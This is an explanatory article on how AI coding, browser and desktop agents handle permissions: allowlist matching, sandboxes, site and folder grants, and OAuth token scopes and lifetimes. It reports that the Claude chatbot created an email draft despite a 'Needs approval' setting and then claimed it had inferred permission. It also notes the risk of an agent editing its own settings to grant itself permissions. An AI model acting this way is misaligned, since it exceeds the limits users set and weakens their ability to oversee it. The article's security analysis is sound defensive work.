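Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, which limits the agent as well as the project's rules. Gemini CLI has a place for project rules, but Google has marked it as non-functional, so rules in a repository currently have no effect. Kiro stores each user's workspace rules outside the repository so that a downloaded project can't add any. This means users can't share approvals through the project, though a company can still distribute deny and ask rules.

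Cursor's reference page recommends committing the project's `permissions.json` to the repository so that teammates inherit the rules. It doesn't mention a step for teammates to review the rules first. Cursor also rereads the file whenever it changes, so a developer who downloads a colleague's latest work could receive a new approval in the middle of a session. Cursor describes its allowlists as a convenience, not a security guarantee.

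Storing approvals in ordinary files creates one more risk, because a coding agent that can edit its own settings can grant itself permissions. Kiro blocks its agent from writing to the permission files, and no user rule can change that. Codex makes the project's `.codex` folder read-only inside the sandbox. Claude Code prompts the user before its agent writes to the protected `.claude` folder, but its bypass mode skips that prompt along with the others. Cursor protects its configuration folder from sandboxed commands, but it also recommends that users who want to review certain actions themselves ask the agent to edit `permissions.json`.

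## How commands are matched against an allowlist

A saved approval prevents another prompt only if the host program recognizes the command when the agent writes it again. Agents rarely write a command exactly the same way twice. They join it with other commands on one line, add options, or put another program in front of it. Claude Code and Codex both split the line into parts and check each part against the rules, but Claude Code compares a command's text, while Codex compares its list of words.

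### From one line to several checks

The procedure that Anthropic documents for Claude Code comes down to four steps:

1. Split the line wherever the shell would start another command, such as at `&&`, at `;` or at `|`, which passes one command's output to the next.
2. Remove harmless wrappers from each part. `timeout 30 npm test` stops the tests after 30 seconds, but the command that matters is still `npm test`.
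3. Compare each part with the deny, ask and allow rules and with the built-in list of read-only commands.
4. Apply the strictest result to the whole line.

If a line *c* has the parts *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, *w* removes wrappers and *r* gives the result for one part, then:

*result*(*c*) = the strictest of *r*(*w*(*c*₁)), …, *r*(*w*(*c*ₘ))

Deny is stricter than ask, and ask is stricter than allow. Suppose the developer has an allow rule for `npm test *` and a deny rule for `git push *`, and the agent wants to run this line:

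`timeout 60 npm test | tail -5 && git add src`

It runs the tests for at most a minute, keeps the last five lines of their output, and marks the changes in the `src` folder for the next commit.

| Part | Without its wrapper | What matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `timeout 60 npm test` | `npm test` | The allow rule `npm test *` | Allow |
| `tail -5` | `tail -5` | The read-only list | Allow |
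| `git add src` | `git add src` | Nothing | Ask |

The strictest result is "ask", so the developer gets a prompt for the whole line. Once a rule also covers `git add`, the same line runs without a prompt. If the agent later adds `&& git push` to the end, the deny rule blocks the whole line, including the tests.

Claude Code usually asks for approval in doubtful cases, such as when it can't fully parse a command, and it asks for any command longer than 10,000 characters. When a command begins by setting environment variables, an allow rule ignores only the variables Anthropic counts as safe. A rule allowing `npm test *` therefore covers `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, but wouldn't cover the same command with an unfamiliar variable in front. Deny rules apply whatever variables are set. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code separately checks whether writing to that file is allowed.

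This caution can be tiring. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer recounts building templates with more than 80 patterns and still getting prompts, often for command lines that moved to a folder, fetched the latest code and listed what had changed. The developer gave up on the patterns and allowed commands broadly instead. Claude Code's documentation now justifies prompting for lines like these, even when each part is read-only, because running git in a different folder can start hooks, scripts stored with that folder's repository.

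Codex splits fewer lines into separate commands. According to OpenAI, it splits a script only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains anything else, such as a variable, a loop or output sent to a file, Codex treats it as one call to the shell. A rule for `npm test` then doesn't match, even if the script only runs the tests. Codex can therefore prompt for approval of harmless scripts, but it doesn't have to interpret complicated ones.

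### Exact, wildcard and prefix rules

A Claude Code rule without a star is an exact rule, so `npm run build` matches that command and nothing longer. Adding a star makes it a wildcard rule, in which the star can stand for several words.

A single space can change which commands a wildcard rule allows. `ls *` covers `ls` and `ls -la`, while `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. A careful starter allowlist for students in UT Austin lecture slides contains `ls*`, so it allows `lsof` too. `lsof` is harmless, but someone who reads the rule as "list files" would misunderstand what it covers.

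It is harder to tell which commands a rule matches when the star is in the middle. `git * main` matches `git log --oneline main`, which reads the main branch's history, but it also matches `git merge main`, which changes files. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included this rule among the allow rules in its sample settings, alongside a deny rule for `git push *`. Claude Code now shows a warning at startup if an allow rule has a star in the same position as in `git * main`.

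Codex uses prefix rules, which compare whole words from the start of the command. A pattern is a list of positions, each holding one word or a set of alternatives. If the pattern has *k* positions *p*₁ to *p*ₖ and the command consists of the words *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the pattern matches when:

*n* ≥ *k*, and *a*ᵢ is one of the words in *p*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *k*

Codex compares whole words, so a rule for `ls` can't match `lsof` by accident. In the pattern `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]`, which OpenAI uses for its own engineers, the third word can be either `view` or `list`. A command must start with the pattern's words in order, with nothing between them, so `gh pr view 7888` matches but the same request with an option between `pr` and `view` doesn't. Unlike Claude Code's exact rules, a prefix rule like this one sets no limit on the words that follow.

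Codex rules can include tests, with commands the rule should cover listed under `match` and commands it shouldn't under `not_match`. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows a rule for `git status` that lists `git status` and `git status --short` under `match` and `git push` under `not_match`. If someone later shortens the pattern to `git`, the `git push` example fails the check before the broader rule takes effect. A separate command, `codex execpolicy check`, shows how a set of rules would treat any command the user enters, but like the examples in the file, it tests only the commands someone thought to try.

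### Three rules for git

Most of git's commands start with the word `git` and a subcommand, such as `log` or `push`, that determines what the program does. How much a rule covers depends mainly on whether it fixes the subcommand. In Claude Code:

| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | That exact command | `git status --short` and everything else |
| `git log *` | `git log` with any options, such as `git log --oneline main` | `git merge`, `git push` and other subcommands |
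| `git *` | Every git command | No git command |

A developer who approves `git *` after seeing `git log --oneline`, which only reads the project's history, also approves unseen merges and pushes. Anthropic therefore advises putting the star after the subcommand, because the words before the first star limit what the rule matches.

In Codex, the pattern `["git", "status"]` would also cover `git status --short`, and `["git"]` would cover every git command. The number of words needed to identify an action varies by program. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to set that number. Barbaste and colleagues report that it keeps two words for `git` and three for `npm run`, so choosing "always allow" for one commit creates a rule for `git commit *`. A language model generated the dictionary. If the `git` entry kept only one word, choosing "always allow" for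 one git command would approve all of them, and the user might not notice.

### Programs that run other programs

An allowlist rule that fixes only the program's name limits very little if the program is designed to run other code. The rule `python *` allows any Python script, and a script can delete files, change settings or send messages. A coding agent writes scripts as part of its normal work, so it supplies both the command and the code that the command runs. The rule therefore allows almost anything the user's account can do.

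OpenAI warns that such broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that its reviewing model is meant to guard. A narrower prefix such as `pnpm run lint`, which checks a project's code for common errors, still runs code that can be changed within the project. But its purpose is recognizable, so a developer can judge whether the agent needs it.

How Claude Code matches a command depends on the program that launches it. It looks past `timeout` to the command inside, as in the example above. It doesn't do this for tools that set up a development environment and then run a command in it, such as `devbox run` or `docker exec`, so a rule for `devbox run *` approves whatever comes after `run`, including a command that deletes the project. Anthropic tells users to write a separate rule for each inner command they want to allow, such as `devbox run npm test`. For some other launchers, including `watch`,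 which runs a command repeatedly, a rule that ends in a star can't grant automatic approval. The developer has to approve each run or write a rule for the exact command.

The allowlist in *Stop asking me* already contained `python`, `node` and `curl`. Because `python` and `node` can run any code the agent writes, the list permitted nearly everything, even though it was long enough to be a nuisance to maintain.

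### What the text of a command leaves out

The tool checks a command's text against its rules before the command runs. The command's effects also depend on the files it reads, the settings in force and the data other computers send back. For example, `npm install` can match the same rule on different days but download different code. Some settings, such as `PATH`, can change which program a name refers to. Claude Code prompts for commands that alter `PATH`, but no pattern can account for everything that affects a program.

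Rules that try to control a command's arguments are also "fragile", according to Anthropic. Its example is an allow rule meant to let `curl`, a program for fetching data, reach only GitHub. The rule fails to match if the agent writes `https` where the rule has `http`, or puts an option before the address.

When an allow rule misses a command this way, the developer gets an unnecessary prompt. A miss in a deny rule is worse, because the command continues to the other rules and may run. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule for shell commands covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The UT Austin slides likewise advise against allowing all shell commands and relying on a deny list to stop dangerous ones. They recommend adding allow rules one at a time, when a prompt is annoying and the student can explain why it's safe to skip. That seems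 sound, since the student has to think about the command before saving a rule.

Vendors can avoid part of the problem by checking something more reliable than a command's text. When Claude Code fetches a page with its own web tool, a rule for `example.com` checks the site's domain name. Narrower designs also check what an argument means, such as the recipient of a payment. Neither approach helps when a script opens a file or connection itself, because the rules don't cover what happens inside the script. For limits that must hold however a command is worded, Anthropic directs users to the sandbox.

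### A grant by place

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits while a command runs, and applies them to every program the command starts. If `npm test` launches a script that tries to write to the developer's photo folder, the system blocks the write, even though `npm test` matched the allowlist. By approving a sandbox, the user in effect gives the agent standing permission to run many different commands within one region of the computer.

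OpenAI's *Sandbox*, its guide to the feature in Codex, lists three modes:

| Codex mode | What the agent can do without asking | Where the limits lie |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Inspect files | Edits, commands and network access need approval |
| `workspace-write` | Read files, edit the project and run routine commands | Edits elsewhere and network access need approval |
| `danger-full-access` | Anything the user's account can do, if approvals are off too | The sandbox sets none |

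A separate setting controls when Codex asks for approval. Under `on-request`, the usual choice, it asks when a command needs to leave the sandbox. Under `never`, it doesn't ask, but the sandbox still applies, so an agent in `workspace-write` mode has to work within the project. OpenAI recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control, where developers can usually recover earlier versions of their files, and `read-only` for other folders. Codex keeps the `.git` folder read-only even in a writable project, so an agent can edit code freely but generally needs approval to commit it.

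The sandbox in Claude Code is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Anthropic explains that sandboxed commands can then write to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. No websites are approved at first, and the first connection to a new one prompts the user. "Yes" allows the site for the session, while "don't ask again" also allows it in later sessions. In auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, though deny rules and specific ask rules still apply.

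In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, the 200 prompts in the earlier example would fall to 32. The figure suggests that most prompts were for commands that didn't need access to anything outside the project. It doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or let through.

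Both vendors limit file and network access together because each limit protects the other. An agent that can reach any website could send out private keys it finds on the disk, and one that can change any file could alter the system to regain network access.

The default settings do little to restrict what agents can read. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys, unless the user blocks them. Duke University's guide for its users, *Introduction and Control Model*, warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost any file, however it was configured. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer Codex feature, still in beta, that lets users mark paths as `read`, `write` or `deny`. A user can make a project writable but deny access to every file ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. The most specific path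 takes precedence, so a user could also deny access to the whole `Documents` folder but allow it for one folder inside.

### Why vendors combine rules with a sandbox

Some ordinary tasks, such as viewing a proposed code change on GitHub, need to cross the sandbox's boundary to reach the network. The user could turn on network access for every command, or write a rule that lets only `gh pr view` run outside the sandbox. OpenAI considers narrow exceptions like this rule often a better fit than broader access.

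A sandbox changes what an allow rule does. The rule normally spares the user a prompt, but most sandboxed commands already run without one, so its main effect is to let commands run outside the sandbox. Codex allow rules do this directly. In Claude Code, the agent may retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside, and a matching allow rule approves the retry too. If a developer saved `npm test *` before turning on the sandbox, the tests may therefore run outside it without a prompt, unless the developer turns off such retries or adds an ask rule for them.

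Each layer catches mistakes that the other misses. In this comparison, the sandbox has Claude Code's default limits, with auto-allow on:

| Mistake | Rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| A changed test script writes to a folder outside the project | Miss it, because `npm test` still matches | Blocks the write |
| A test script connects to an unfamiliar website | Miss it for the same reason | Holds the connection until someone approves the site |
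| The agent runs `git clean` and deletes new files in the project | Catch it if an ask or deny rule covers `git clean` | Misses it, because the project is writable |
| The agent sends unfinished code to an approved server | Catch it if a rule covers `git push` | Misses it, because the server is approved |
| A command prints a file of passwords | Catch it only if a rule recognizes the command and the file | Misses it unless the user has blocked the file |
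| The agent sends an email through a connector | Catch it if a rule covers that tool | Misses it, because connectors run outside |

The sandbox allows both wanted and unwanted changes inside the project, since both are writes to an approved place. Its network limits have the same defect. They check a site's name but normally not what a command sends there, so approving a site as large as `github.com` leaves many possible destinations open. Rules can separate `git push` from `git log`, but they don't check what a script does once it starts.

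Not all coding agents combine the two. Barbaste and colleagues found built-in sandboxes in Codex and Gemini CLI and an optional one in Claude Code, while OpenCode and several others had none. The developers of Pi, a small open-source agent, deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Claude Code's defaults partly support that argument, because if the sandbox can't start, the program runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the limits. The risk of misunderstanding is a reason to make such failures obvious, but a weak reason to omit a control that stops the first two mistakes in the table.

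A sandbox also limits a command only while the command runs, and any files the command writes remain afterward. OpenAI advises particular care with scripts and build steps, because another program or person may later run them outside the sandbox. If an agent edits a project's build script inside the sandbox and the developer later runs it from an ordinary terminal, the script runs with the developer's full access.

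## Approvals by website, app and folder in browser and desktop agents

When a coding agent asks to run `git push`, the developer can tell roughly what the command will do. A browser or desktop agent mostly clicks and types, and its tool call may contain little more than the word "click" and a screen position. The same click might open a product photo on one page and pay for an order on another.

An allowlist of clicks would therefore have little use. A rule that allowed all clicks would allow almost everything, and a rule for one button would fail as soon as the website moved it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft instead grant access by website, application or folder. Like a sandbox, this kind of grant allows unwanted actions as well as wanted ones, so Anthropic and OpenAI also require separate confirmation for certain actions, such as deleting files or making a booking.

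### Website permissions in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, lets Claude work in the user's own browser, including on pages where the user is signed in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual, Claude asks before it acts. In Auto, an automated check reviews each action and Claude asks only when it needs to. In Skip, Claude acts without prompts or the automated check. Auto is the default in the newer version of the side panel, so many users will rarely see a website prompt unless they change the mode.

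In Manual mode, the newer panel offers "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny". The older panel starts with a plan that lists the websites Claude would use and the steps it would take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work on those websites but needs permission before going to any others.

On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action, and the prompt includes the option "Always allow actions on this site". Choosing it gives Claude standing permission for most actions on the site, though Anthropic warns that Claude may take unintended ones. Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. Anthropic also prohibits some actions regardless of what the user has allowed, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails. Users can revoke the permission by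 removing the website from "Your approved sites" in the extension's settings, which also show a history of permissions.

The guide describes Skip mode as one in which Claude doesn't pause to ask, but it also lists sensitive information and authorizations as needing explicit permission in every mode. Because these descriptions conflict, it is safer to assume that no prompt will appear.

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can keep working after the user shuts down their own. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists three settings for access to new websites. "Always ask" is the default. "Auto approve" lets ChatGPT review the web address and ask the user only if it seems unsafe. OpenAI advises against "Always allow", which covers every website in ChatGPT but only one in Anthropic's extension. Users can also allow or block individual websites, and those choices override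 the general setting.

The user can change all of these choices under Settings > Cloud browser. After the user signs in to a website, the cloud browser stays signed in for later tasks until the sign-in expires or the user clears the site's cookies. Clearing cookies is a separate step from changing the access setting, so a user who changes only the setting may leave the agent's browser signed in.

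A website permission can also broaden as the product changes. OpenAI's July 2026 version of the same page described a cloud browser that couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments, and stopped if a task required either. By August, users could sign in, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. Access to a shop's website may now include the user's account, order history and saved addresses.

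### One shop, three acts

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare kettles and permanently allows the website of a shop that has saved the user's address and payment card. In later tasks, the agent might browse the site again, change the delivery address or place an order. If the website permission were the only check, the agent could do all three without asking the user. Because the card is saved, the agent might be able to place the order without typing anything.

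A separate check on consequential acts changes this. For an act *a* on a website *s*:

*result*(*a*, *s*) = the stricter of *site*(*s*) and *act*(*a*)

Here *site*(*s*) is "allow", because the user has approved the shop, so the result depends on how the product treats the act:

| Act on the allowed website | Website permission alone | Claude in Chrome, Manual mode | ChatGPT cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
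| Compare kettles | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Change the delivery address | Runs | Asks, if Claude treats the address as sensitive information | Asks, if ChatGPT treats the change as consequential |
| Place the order | Runs | Prohibited | Asks |

The address change is the hardest to classify. OpenAI's confirmations are for actions that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Changing an address costs nothing and the user can change it back, but it determines where the next parcel goes. If the agent changes the address on Monday and the user confirms an order on Friday, the confirmation reveals the change only if it shows the address as well as the price. Anthropic's rule covers entering sensitive information, so it may not apply if the agent picks an old address from a saved list instead of typing one.

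Website permissions are also more reliable than rules about purchases, because the host program only has to compare a web address with a list. Applying a purchase rule requires recognizing that a particular click will make a purchase, and the button that places an order may be labeled only "Continue". OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "designed to request confirmation" before such actions, which is a weaker promise than a limit enforced by the operating system. Anthropic's ban on purchases spares the user from judging each one, but it also works only if Claude recognizes the purchase.

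### Application permissions

Outside the browser, an agent can operate desktop programs by looking at screenshots and controlling the pointer and keyboard. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude in the desktop agent Cowork first looks for a connector (a direct link to an outside service such as Gmail), then tries a browser, and operates desktop programs this way last.

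Claude asks before it uses each application. Panaversity's *Computer Use*, a course on working with agents, lists the choices as "Allow for this session" and "Deny", so approvals last only for that session. Users can also put applications on a blocklist, which makes Claude's requests to use them fail automatically. Anthropic blocks some sensitive applications by default, including investment and cryptocurrency platforms.

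Approval for an application can be as broad as approval for a website. Permission to use a mail program covers reading a message, sending one and emptying the trash. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring money or deleting files, but warns that it may occasionally perform them anyway.

An agent's actions in an approved application can also affect applications the user hasn't approved. If Claude clicks a link in an approved mail program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Some links confirm a subscription or accept an invitation as soon as they open, so the click alone may do something the user didn't want.

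ChatGPT's desktop app has permanent approvals for applications. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, users choose which programs ChatGPT can use under Settings > Computer use and remove old approvals from the "Always-allowed apps" list. Allowed websites for Chrome are on the same settings page, while those for the app's built-in browser are under Settings > Browser. The cloud browser has a separate list, so a user who no longer wants ChatGPT on a shop's website may need to check three places.

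### Folder permissions in Windows and Cowork

Microsoft has tested a system in which Windows itself prompts the user about an agent's access to files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the preview for volunteer testers as it stood in December 2025. Each agent gets its own Windows account, so the operating system can give it less access than the user has. The user chooses "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent.

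"Allow Always" gives the agent access to six folders whenever it needs them: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The choice covers all six, so a user who wants an agent to sort holiday photos also gives it access to any tax returns in Documents. To undo this, the user selects the agent under Settings > System > AI Components > Agents and changes the choice in the "Files" section. The agent can still reach any folder open to every account on the computer.

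These choices improved on earlier test versions, in which turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to all six folders. They still fall short of Microsoft's principle, stated on the same page, that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". A permanent grant to six folders meets none of these criteria, though limiting it to one agent helps. Windows also has separate permissions for the connectors through which agents use File Explorer and System Settings. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reports that users can choose to always allow each connector, allow it once or never allow it.

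Microsoft has since added finer limits, which developers and company administrators set instead of the user. The limits specify which files and network addresses an agent can use, and Windows enforces them. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview in June, and *Microsoft Execution Containers* announced the general release that October. Unlike the six-folder choice, these limits can separate reading from writing. In Microsoft's example, an agent updating a website can edit the site's code and read the live server's configuration but can't change that configuration.

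Claude Cowork lets users choose the folders where Claude can read and change files. Claude must still ask before permanently deleting a file, whichever mode the user has selected. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* suggests creating a dedicated working folder, which keeps the grant narrow without extra settings. The desktop version of Claude Code remembers the permission mode the user last picked for each folder, so the choice of folder also affects how often the user sees prompts.

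### How the settings worked in practice

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested how permissions worked in practice in five products: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and Codex. They set up new accounts, gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the experiment, and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They then repeated tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the permissions and checked whether the agents had lost access.

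When the researchers set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, it created one without asking. The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their instructions. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the log supports the main finding. The researchers reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

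An unsent draft does little harm, and the researchers had asked for it. But a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to approve each use, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, as of November 2026, a tool set to "Needs approval" asks for permission in Manual mode but runs without asking in Auto mode unless an automated check flags the action as risky. Anthropic is also gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting, meant to prompt the user before each use of a tool in every mode, in both chat and Cowork. The setting applies only to the chosen tool, so Claude may be able to get the same information through another one. If the user later picks "Always allow" for that tool, even on a phone, that replaces "Always ask".

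In Auto mode, setting a tool to "Always allow" exempts it from the automated check, so its actions run without review unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. This is the main change when a user switches from "Needs approval", because Auto mode already shows few prompts. The user may expect only to see fewer prompts.

Michael and Roesner found that reopened Cowork sessions kept their permissions. They also found no way to withdraw folder access in the app. As far as they could tell, users had to rely on the operating system's controls or uninstall Cowork.

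Anthropic has since moved new Cowork tasks to its own servers. These tasks can reach connected folders only while the desktop app is open, so closing the app cuts off access temporarily. On the Pro and Max plans, though, tasks that users started on their own computers before October 6 still run there. Neither of Anthropic's two Cowork guides explains how to disconnect a folder. Deleting an old task should at least prevent anyone from reopening it with its permissions intact, but the user also loses the record of the work.

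ChatGPT's agent mode controlled a remote browser for which users couldn't set any permissions, and where it opened Gmail without the approval that the ordinary chatbot needed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists protections including confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites, but OpenAI decided when these applied. The company has since retired agent mode. The cloud browser that replaced it for web tasks lets users allow or block individual websites, though OpenAI still decides which actions on those sites count as consequential.

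When the researchers tested the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot, it instead asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance. By late August, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* described several standing permissions for connected services. A user can let ChatGPT read without asking but require approval for changes, or allow only actions that ChatGPT considers low-risk. Some prompts also offer "Always allow", which covers supported future actions in that connected account. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

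A user can later set the permission back to "Always ask", but ChatGPT stays connected to the account until the user disconnects the account.

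## OAuth scopes and tokens for connected accounts

Setting a tool back to "Always ask" doesn't disconnect ChatGPT from an account, because the connection depends on a second permission, which the account's provider keeps. When a user connects Gmail to an agent, Google issues the host program a token, a string of characters that the program sends with each request instead of a password. Google and many other providers issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes as a way for a third-party application to obtain "limited access" to a web service. In practice, the limits on what the application can do, and for how long, are often loose.

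### From consent to token

Suppose a user who is moving house asks an agent to get quotes from three moving companies by email. The agent needs to send messages and read the replies. Connecting it to Gmail takes six steps, which Google documents for app developers:

1. The host program sends the user's browser to Google with a list of OAuth scopes, labels that each name a kind of access. This host asks for `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`.
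2. The user signs in to Google and sees a consent screen with the access the host wants.
3. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the host with an authorization code.
4. The host exchanges the code for an access token and, if it asked for one, a refresh token.
5. The host sends the access token with each request to read or send mail, and Google checks that the token's scopes cover the request.
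6. When the access token expires, the host sends Google the refresh token and gets a new access token.

The host never learns the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), from the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a simpler case in which a printing service fetches a customer's photos from another website without knowing the customer's login. The code in steps 3 and 4 keeps the tokens out of the browser's address bar.

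The user can also agree to part of the request. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* describes a consent screen that lists permissions separately. If the user accepts just one, the host still gets a token, but it has to check which scopes it received. If the user allowed reading and refused sending, the agent could compare the quotes, but the user would have to write the emails.

The user takes no part after step 3. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* notes that a desktop program can use the account while running in the background, so the host can repeat step 6 when the user is away.

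### Months of access from one consent

A Google access token lasts about an hour (3,599 seconds, according to a developer's question on the forum of the login company Auth0, *When does the the Google access_token expire*). The refresh token lasts much longer, and none of the six steps records the task, so if the user picks a moving company after a week, the host can still read and send mail the week after. A host that refreshes once an hour would get 24 × 180 = 4,320 access tokens in 180 days, all from one consent.

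Google cancels a refresh token that nobody has used for six months. If the host uses its refresh token at times *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on, and the idle limit is *d*, the token survives as long as:

*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ < *d* for every *i*

One refresh every five months is therefore enough to maintain access indefinitely, unless something else ends it. Unlike Android's automatic reset, Google's limit depends on the host's activity rather than the user's, so it never applies to a connection that the user has forgotten but the software still uses. Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant token has been expired or revoked*, a guide from a company that sells software for connecting apps, advises developers to use each token at least every few days. That is sensible advice for keeping a product working, but following it prevents the one form of expiry that would have removed old connections.

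According to a recent IETF draft on expiry, refresh tokens obtain new access tokens within an existing authorization but don't grant or renew the authorization itself. The one-hour limit therefore reduces the damage if someone steals an access token, but it doesn't determine how long the user's consent lasts. The draft describes letting the user set a time limit on that consent. Under an earlier version, IETF's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), no refresh token or access token may outlast that limit. The user in the example could then allow a month for the move.

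*Access Token Lifetime*, a page on a reference site about OAuth, describes services that issue short-lived access tokens without refresh tokens, so the user has to sign in again when the token expires. Companies that use Google Cloud can require their staff to sign in again after 1 to 24 hours, which also interrupts outside apps that hold the Cloud Platform scope. An agent working overnight may then stop halfway through its task, which is why developers like refresh tokens.

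### What Gmail's scopes leave open

Google publishes a list of Gmail scopes with a short description of each. These are the ones most relevant to an email agent:

| Scope | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Seeing labels and headers, such as the sender, but not the body | Which messages |
| `gmail.readonly` | Reading messages and settings | Which messages |
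| `gmail.send` | Sending email as the user | The recipients, the content and the number of messages |
| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending email | Whether the user sees a draft before it goes out |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, writing and sending email | Nearly everything except immediate permanent deletion |
| Full access | All of the above and permanent deletion | Everything in the mailbox |

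The agent needs to write to three companies, but `gmail.send` lets it email anyone about anything. It needs to read perhaps a dozen replies, but `gmail.readonly` lets it read the whole mailbox, which for many people contains years of medical letters and password-reset messages. No scope on the list is limited to one sender, one folder or the past month.

A cautious user might want an agent to write drafts but leave the sending to them. The narrowest Gmail scope that lets an outside agent manage drafts also lets it send them, so the host program has to block sending because Google can't.

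Google sorts the scopes by how closely it reviews the apps that request them. It classes `gmail.send` as "sensitive" and `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", its strictest class, which can require a security assessment if the app stores the data on servers. This ranking makes sense if the main worry is a company that collects people's mail. With an agent, sending may be the greater risk, because nobody can take back a message once the recipient has read it. Google's review also covers only the app and its maker, not what an agent decides to send.

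A few Gmail scopes let an add-on, a small program inside Gmail, see messages or send mail only while the user is interacting with it. These scopes come close to "only while I am at the keyboard", an option that Claude Code's command prompt lacks, but they are no use to an agent that works while the user is away.

Whoever builds the connection, not the user, chooses the scopes on the consent screen. In the forum post *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user of the automation tool n8n wanted only to send email from Gmail. Google's consent screen also listed permission to read, modify and fully control the mailbox, and the user suspected that n8n had added these scopes.

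### Asking later or for less

Standards writers have tried several ways to narrow this kind of consent. The most common is incremental authorization, in which an app requests each scope when it first needs it. Google recommends this approach and gives the example of an app that waits to request calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar". The moving agent could ask for permission to send email at the start and for permission to read the mailbox once replies were due. If the user phoned the companies instead, they would never have to let the agent read their mailbox.

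A request for new scopes usually adds to those the user has already granted. An IETF draft on incremental authorization describes consent screens that typically hide the earlier scopes or mark them as approved. Google's screen has shown them again, and GMass' *OAuth incremental authorization is useless*, a post from the maker of an email tool, objects that the full list may scare users out of consenting. That may be true, but the user is agreeing to the full list and has few other occasions to see it.

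Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, replace or supplement the scope label with a structured description of the requested access. A scope might permit "payments", while a rich request could specify one payment of €45 to one electricity company. An email service could in principle accept a request to write to three named addresses, but it would have to define a format for such requests and check every message against the approved addresses. Google's list of Gmail scopes has none that limit recipients.

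Step-up authentication, defined in RFC 9470 the same year, lets a service refuse a request when the token permits the action but the user's last sign-in is too old or too weak. The service can then demand a fresh sign-in, perhaps with a second factor such as a security key. This confirms that the user is present, but it confirms that they approve of the action only if the service also shows them what the agent is about to do.

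Token revocation, defined in RFC 7009 (2013), is a standard way for an app to tell the provider that a token is no longer needed. When an app revokes a refresh token, the provider should also cancel the access tokens issued under the same consent, if it can. A host program could revoke its tokens as soon as the user picks a moving company. This is the easiest remedy for access that outlasts its task, but the host has to detect that the task is over and revoke access that might be convenient later.

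Of the four, only incremental authorization has an obvious place in the Model Context Protocol, the standard that many agents now use. The protocol lists the specifications its authorization rules build on, and RFC 9396, RFC 9470 and RFC 7009 aren't among them.

### How an MCP server asks for more access

An MCP server is software that offers tools to an agent, such as tools for a company's shared files. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026, July 28 version) makes authorization optional and bases it on OAuth. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the host are meant to skip this process and get their credentials from the computer's settings, so connecting one may not involve a consent screen.

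To connect to a server over the web, the host first sends a request without a token, and the server rejects it with an error that can name the scopes it requires, such as `files:read`. The host looks up which authorization server handles consent, opens the user's browser there and follows the usual OAuth steps. If the error names no scopes, the host requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the user depends on the server's developer to have kept it short.

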